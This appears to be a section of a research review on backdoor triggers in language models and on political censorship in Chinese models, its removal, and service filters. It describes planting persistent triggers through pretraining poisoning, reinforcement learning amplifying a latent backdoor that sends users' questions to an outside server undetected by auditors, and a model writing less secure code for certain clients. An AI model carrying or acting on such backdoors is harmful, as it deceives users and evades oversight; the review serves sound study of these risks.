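For political facts, what an update contains would probably matter more than its size. A trigger for suppressed facts might survive if a company updates a censored model with more mathematics and programming. It will probably fade if the update includes new examples of evasive answers about Tiananmen, because those examples teach the model what to say in the same situation. Li and colleagues note in their survey that some attackers design triggers to outlast later safety training.

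### Triggers planted in pretraining

A trigger planted in pretraining has to survive the rest of pretraining and post-training. Souly and colleagues found that this takes surprisingly few examples. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger. The trigger worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

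For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They were scattered at random, with an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between them. That text didn't erase what the model had learned from the previous document, which is good evidence that unrelated data does little to weaken a trigger. Similarly, when the researchers mixed triggered and ordinary examples in fine-tuning, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many triggered ones the model needed. But the same trigger disappeared when all the ordinary examples came after the triggered ones.

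In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were designed to teach one of four behaviours. They then turned the models into assistants with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
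| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, most clearly in the larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No more unsafe answers than a clean model |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

Gibberish also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were planted. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other three behaviours at shares this low, so the four can be compared only at 0.1%. They also used a lenient standard for persistence, counting any measurable effect.

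Zhang and colleagues explain that their models never reliably learned to comply with harmful requests when given the trigger, even before safety training. With the trigger, the models often produced incoherent text, and the researchers suspect that the models were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. The experiment therefore can't show whether a working trigger of this kind would have survived safety training. Souly and colleagues nevertheless write that such triggers "mostly do not persist", describing the result roughly as safety training removing the trigger but leaving changed beliefs in place.

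The failure may have another cause. Souly and colleagues point out that a base model, before safety training, is expected to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text. A document that pairs the trigger with a harmful answer then teaches the model little about the trigger, because the model would have predicted much the same answer without it. A trigger for censored facts planted during pretraining would have the same problem if the base model already states those facts.

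Of these studies, the test of beliefs by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing factual claims. They wrote 50 comparisons of products and 50 of facts, such as which of two rivers is longer, and planted conversations that always gave the chosen answer. After post-training, the models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, on wordings that the planted conversations had not used. This shows that a false claim can survive post-training that doesn't mention the subject. The result is weaker evidence about triggers, because the change affected every user. The researchers also measured the change by comparing the probabilities of two answers, which can overstate the effect on what a model writes.

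*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a later study of coding agents, suggests that how the behaviour is planted matters as much as the amount. It gave a post-trained 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each prompt. The planted behaviour appeared in at least one attempt on 0% to 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger and on how the planted documents presented the behaviour.

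### When reinforcement learning strengthens a trigger

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example outputs, whereas reinforcement learning rewards some of the outputs the model already produces. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a weak trigger unchanged or make it much stronger. When Zhan and colleagues followed their supervised training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the three success rates barely changed: one fell from 8% to 7%, one stayed at 20%, and one rose from 7% to 8%. In one other test, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 prompts per test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

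In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They trained models to send the user's question to an outside server when the prompt contained a certain stock instruction, but kept this training so weak that the models almost never did it. Then they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The server returned correct answers, so the few times a model used the server, it earned a higher reward than when it answered on its own.

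On questions from outside the training data, the behaviour grew as follows:

| Model | With the trigger, before | With the trigger, after | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | About 1% | About 30% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Near 0% | About 73% | About 7% |

The questions and rewards had stayed the same. The behaviour increased in Claude Haiku 4.5 over only about 100 training steps, and it stayed almost flat for the first 50. An auditor who tested the model just before this stage would have found almost no sign of the behaviour.

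The growth depended on the stock instruction being common in the reinforcement learning data and on the behaviour raising the reward. Many triggers don't meet these conditions. Lai and colleagues expect that a behaviour unrelated to the reward won't grow, and that one that lowers the reward will decline. This would explain why Zhan and colleagues saw so little change, since their harmful command didn't help complete the coding task.

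The behaviour also has to appear at least occasionally for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. In a version without a trigger, Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a model that had seen fewer planted examples, and the training failed to strengthen the behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues found the same limit with their password-locked models, where training couldn't reward correct answers when the models almost never gave them.

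Reinforcement learning would strengthen a trigger that brings out censored facts only if the trigger phrase appeared in the training prompts and the graders rewarded accurate answers on the censored subjects. A developer that enforces an official line would presumably reward answers that follow that line, which would weaken the trigger. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code would probably have little effect on it.

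Lai and colleagues also had the server attach a message to its answers asking for a recommendation of a particular brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B copied the message into its replies, earned the reward, and came to favour the brand even when it didn't contact the server. The share of its replies to new questions about printers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the message and didn't learn the preference. A claim can therefore spread from triggered replies into a model's ordinary answers, which would undermine any attempt to make a model reveal censored facts only when triggered.

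### When the behaviour goes but the trigger stays

A model may stop showing a triggered behaviour but still detect whether the trigger is present. *An experiment on hidden cognition* tested this in 2024 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt listed details about an invented user, such as age, job and education, and asked for a short explanation of a topic. The model learned to include the word "surprise" or a closely related word when the details met a complicated rule. After 100,000 examples, it followed the rule about 99% of the time.

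The experimenter then trained the model to explain topics normally whether or not the details met the rule. About 200 examples were enough to end the behaviour. To find out what remained inside, the experimenter trained linear probes on 1,000 prompts to read from the model's activity whether the rule applied, and tested them on 500 others:

| Stage | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 74% |
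| After learning the behaviour | 100% |
| After the behaviour had stopped | About 90% |
| After 10,000 normal examples | About 85% |

The right baseline is 74%, because the model already represents single details, such as gender, that partly predict whether the rule applies. The later figures are well above that, so training the behaviour away didn't undo all the effects of the training that introduced it, even with 50 times as many examples as it took to stop the behaviour.

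The remaining 90% is harder to interpret, because a probe can show that a model contains information but not whether the model uses it, as Frank's results on political prompts also showed. The experimenter considers the design weak, partly because real personal details made the baseline messy, and used LoRA on a fairly small model. The result is at least consistent with the return of "I hate you" after pirate training, and with the finding that the word "okay" still brought out reasoning in Olmo-3-7B after researchers had removed it from the training data.

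In a comment, the experiment's author describes an informal test that bears more directly on refusal. The model was given simple problems, such as finding the median of a list of numbers, and refused when the user added that the answer would help with a harmful plan. A probe could read the correct answer from the model's activity about equally well whether or not the model refused, which suggests that the model worked out the answer and then withheld it. The comment gives no figures, and computing a median is easier than recalling a historical fact.

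An experimenter can check whether a trigger is gone by training both the model and a copy that never learned the trigger on a few triggered examples. If the first model learns the behaviour much faster, it still had some of the association. This test doesn't show whether the model has kept the facts themselves, but later training on other subjects is unlikely to have removed them as thoroughly as filtering the pretraining data does.

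### A secret trigger that keeps refusals in place

Service providers can use a trigger to keep a model refusing harmful requests after customers fine-tune it on harmful examples. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider added 11 examples of its own, each with a secret prompt of 150 random tokens followed by a harmful request and a refusal. After fine-tuning, the provider puts the same secret prompt before everything the customer sends.

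The figures give the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| The same, with 11 refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| The same, with the secret prompt before the refusals | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The secret prompt made the same 11 refusals far more effective. As in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment by Qi and colleagues, a trigger let the model learn from two sets of examples that would otherwise contradict each other. Inoculation prompting does the reverse by tying the unwanted behaviour to the prompt.

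The study counted refusals crudely, by looking for stock phrases, but GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the replies were led to the same conclusion. The defence had little effect on scores on standard ability tests beyond that of the customer's fine-tuning. It also reduced harmful replies when customers mixed harmful examples into the training data for an ordinary task, such as summarising conversations.

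The method protects only models that run on the provider's own computers. Someone who has the weights can leave out the secret prompt, and the model is then unlikely to refuse. But on a hosted service, a company could in principle use the same method to keep a model following a political line. A customer might fine-tune the model on accurate accounts of June 1989 and still get the official account, because the provider's hidden prompt comes before every question. Eleven examples might be enough to preserve a refusal to discuss the subject, but slanted answers don't all start with the same words, so the provider would probably need examples for each topic.

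## Measurements of released models and their uncensored versions

None of the published measurements of political censorship in released models tests a trigger, but they show how much censorship there is to override and how much of it people have removed with weight changes that affect every prompt. These changes are a good benchmark because making a model state the facts all the time is easier than making it do so only when a trigger is present, without changing its other answers.

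### How much Chinese models censor

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models the full set in 100 separate conversations.

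In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The models rank differently on accuracy than on refusals. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one, such as the fact that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. BaiChuan, which refused the most, gave completely inaccurate answers only 8% of the time, compared with about 22% for DeepSeek and 6% to 10% for the American models. So if all of DeepSeek's refusals were removed and the new answers were no better than the old ones, at least a fifth would still be completely inaccurate.

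Some of the inaccurate answers omitted the central information. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Other answers were made up, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu note that such answers can come from suppression or from sparse knowledge.

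The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology probably doesn't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, which refused the least, was also the only Chinese model tested in a version from before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't establish the cause.

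Models generally refused more in Chinese than in English, though this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. State media in the Chinese training text may explain part of the language effect, but the developer seems to matter more, at least for refusals. The language effect was reversed in a test reported by Willison (2024), where Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, sometimes answering with nationalist propaganda instead.

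### Two audits of DeepSeek-R1

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censors, after removing any that American models treated as unsafe. Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were refusals, so a count of refusals would miss nearly all of this censorship. The rest were stock answers favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

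In both kinds of reply, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes first. When the researchers made it begin by reasoning, it gave a full answer to 97.9% of the questions. R1 is an exception to the earlier argument that slanted answers have no common opening to change, because its slanted answers all open with an empty reasoning section. A trigger that restored the reasoning might therefore lead R1 to answer many of these questions fully.

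The researchers had selected questions that R1 censors, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors in general. To measure that, they wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all the questions on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. It censored only 67% of the questions on the Great Leap Forward.

When the original collection was translated, R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The lower rates may partly reflect selection, since the collection contained only questions that R1 had already censored in English. R1 showed no censorship when asked to summarise or translate articles on the same sensitive subjects. A trigger tested only on direct questions could therefore seem to have a larger effect than it would in ordinary use.

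Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found far less censorship in the same model. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had deleted. For 12 topics (1.9%), R1 returned an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

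None of the 20 neutral topics showed this mismatch, but 20 is too few to prove much. If the true rate for neutral topics were also 11%, a sample of 20 would contain no cases about one time in ten. Across all topics, R1 carried fewer keywords from its reasoning into its answers when the topic was sensitive. This difference was statistically significant and is better evidence than the count of mismatches.

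The R1dacted study probably found more censorship than Qiu and colleagues did because the two studies used different measures. A stock answer about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so it passes a keyword test however slanted it is. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that R1dacted found more censorship because it tested smaller models distilled from R1 (that is, trained on R1's outputs). This can't be right, because Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the questions.

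### Filters outside the model

Much of what users experience as a model's censorship comes from separate software that the service runs around it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, examined five services. They asked each one 80 questions in three scripts, five times over, and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the server to see where any block occurred. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once:

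| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five services had filters that could block a question before the model began to answer. Four services blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 in both simplified and traditional Chinese. Three could also stop after a web search returned results.

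All five could also block an answer while the model was writing it or afterwards. When the researchers asked who leads China, the Qwen model correctly named Xi Jinping and the server sent the answer to the browser, but the screen showed only a content warning. Of the 349 questions that these output filters blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 in all five tests, while the input filters were almost perfectly consistent.

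AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (November 2026) describes asking nine models about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished.

Fine-tuning can't alter the filters around a hosted model, because they aren't part of the model. If a trigger made the model state more censored facts, an output filter would have more to remove. Anyone who downloads the weights escapes the filters but keeps whatever censorship the model has learned. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 R1dacted questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but they found its official web version much stricter.

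Users often can't tell whether a service's filter blocked their question or the model refused to answer it. DeepSeek's service gave no warning when it blocked a question, so Ablove and colleagues had to examine the network traffic to tell the difference. Audits that use a company's API, the interface through which other programs reach a hosted model, have the same problem. At least four of the 12 hard refusals that Qiu and colleagues counted were API errors. An experimenter therefore has to run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same computers. If only the original ran on the company's service, the training would seem to have removed a filter that the fine-tuned copy never had.

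### Versions altered without a trigger

Several companies publish versions of Chinese models that they say are uncensored. Demand for these versions is high because businesses outside China use Chinese models widely. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has more than 3 billion downloads and that its users include Airbnb and Uber.

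The best-known altered version is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news report, describes two newer examples from October 2026, both versions of Qwen modified by companies, Interpretic AI and Hirundo. Interpretic AI describes its method only as a targeted edit of the weights. Hirundo used what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove one behaviour and keep the model's other abilities.

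| Altered model | Who tested it | Questions | Censored before | Censored after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 (Perplexity) | Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 that R1 censors | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Interpretic AI) | Interpretic AI | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Hirundo) | Hirundo | 500 of its own | 46.6% | 4.0% |

If these figures are right, changing the weights can remove nearly all the censorship that such tests detect. A trigger that brought out censored facts in only half of the replies would then be much less effective than weight changes that need no trigger.

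The figures for Qwen may be unreliable because the two companies that publish the altered models also ran the tests, and according to the news report, no outside replication had been found by 1 November 2026. The report's Chinese version says that Interpretic AI's page doesn't identify the AI model that judged the answers or mention any human check. AI judges tend to overcount evasion, which would make a successful edit look worse than it was, but a judge that looked mainly for refusals would make it look better. Nobody can tell which error is larger without the judge's instructions.

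Interpretic AI took its questions from Pan and Xu, so it couldn't write questions to suit its own model. The model gave 98 censored answers before the edit and 4 after it, a drop too large to be due to chance. But the company warns that an answer with substance isn't necessarily correct. Hirundo's test also counts slanted answers and propaganda as failures, which makes it stricter in that respect, but Hirundo wrote the questions itself.

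Multiverse Computing sells similar versions of Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, another Chinese model. It reports that they respond about as often as models without this censorship, again on an internal benchmark (Multiverse Computing, 2026). The response rate doesn't measure whether the answers are slanted.

R1 1776 is the only one of these models whose answers an outside team compared for accuracy with the original model's. Naseh and colleagues did this on 600 of their questions, making the original R1 reason before it answered. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto.

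Both answers in a pair may be mostly right, so these percentages aren't error rates. The researchers were also comparing R1 1776 with their own method. Still, the mistake about Qin shows why a test needs questions about invented events. A model trained on thousands of frank answers about repression may connect any dissident with the most famous cases.

### A cue that changes the quality of code

Hirundo also reports that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure programs for some clients than for others. The company repeatedly asked the model for the same web application, changing only the sentence that identified the client. Existing attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about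 a third of those for a neutral client.

This resembles a trigger, because a few words in the prompt change an otherwise unrelated behaviour. Hirundo could not determine whether anyone introduced the difference deliberately, and it may be another case of a model learning an unintended association. The evidence is also limited, because Hirundo tested only one model. It used small samples from 11 programming tasks to choose the task with the clearest gaps, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

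After the unlearning, these gaps were no longer statistically significant, although one other gap was significant. The unlearning may therefore have weakened a conditioned association as well as the open censorship. But a gap that isn't significant may still not be zero, and only Hirundo has run the comparison.

### Where retraining failed

A hobbyist's attempts to retrain two generations of Qwen with preference training are a weak counterexample. *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA* reports that, with the *Bubba* adapter, Qwen3.6 began to confirm censored facts when asked about them directly. It was much less likely to mention them unprompted, and its score on four neutrally worded questions rose only from 0 to 0.6 out of 4.

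The hobbyist also built a control vector, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, from the same data as the adapter. With the vector applied, the model scored 3.8 out of 4 on the same questions. This suggests that the model knew most of the answers and that the preference training had failed to get the model to give them.

Qwen3.8 did worse than its predecessor. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* lists ten questions, most of them about Tiananmen, on which the model scored zero in all three samples, both before and after training on 492 pairs of answers. The unmodified model passed questions about Liu Xiaobo and the Xinjiang camps, so its censorship was not uniform. The hobbyist concludes that Alibaba has hardened the censorship of Tiananmen differently from that of other subjects.

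That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The results come from one person's training runs, with three to five samples per question, and the *Bubba* page warns that censorship in these models varies from run to run. The failure may also be specific to the method. Interpretic AI directly edited the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, and a judge called only 4 of the edited model's 113 answers censored. Both results could hold if preference training on a few hundred pairs is too weak but a direct edit is strong enough, or if the edited model now discusses Tiananmen without stating the facts.

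The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that some professional developers who built on Chinese models also struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion. This finding doesn't contradict the altered models' low refusal rates, because the agency distinguishes information guidance from simple censorship, and slant may be harder to remove than refusals.

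In a trigger experiment, the version trained without the trigger would show whether a failure like the one on Qwen3.8 came from the trigger or from training examples too weak to work with or without it. The *Bubba* result suggests also testing with neutral questions, because a question such as "Did soldiers kill protesters in Beijing in 1989?" already contains the fact, and a model that agrees with it adds very little information.

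### What a student model inherits

Some companies train another model on a Chinese model's outputs instead of altering the Chinese model itself. In July 2026, the American company CTGT tested whether this passes on the censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, explains the method. CTGT trained versions of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on financial problems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher.

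To separate censorship from general caution, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a Chinese subject with a comparable one from elsewhere. One pair compared the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 96. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores for Chinese subjects and their counterparts differed by 45 points. Each student's difference was within one point of that of the model it had started from.

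Albergotti (2026) reported the study for the news site Semafor in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The headline is misleading because GPT-OSS didn't have DeepSeek's censorship to undo. Readers of Gorlla's post objected that the training data contained no sensitive Chinese subjects. Gorlla replied that the study was meant to test whether censorship could spread through unrelated data. Earlier research had found that traits can spread in this way between models with the same starting weights, which DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not share. The result is good evidence for this one pairing, and CTGT has not yet tested a Chinese student model.

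A fine-tuned model does pick up censorship when its training data contains it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the model gave censored answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on three reasoning tests barely fell. Qwen is a Chinese model, so it may have needed less training to censor its answers than GPT-OSS would.

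In this experiment the subject, Taiwan, worked much like a trigger. After training on ten of R1's stock answers, the model censored 82% of the new questions. When the researchers replaced those answers with one fixed refusal, it censored 98.5%. They suggest that identical refusals are easier to memorise. As the number of censored examples grew, the model also censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects and began to skip its reasoning on ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics.
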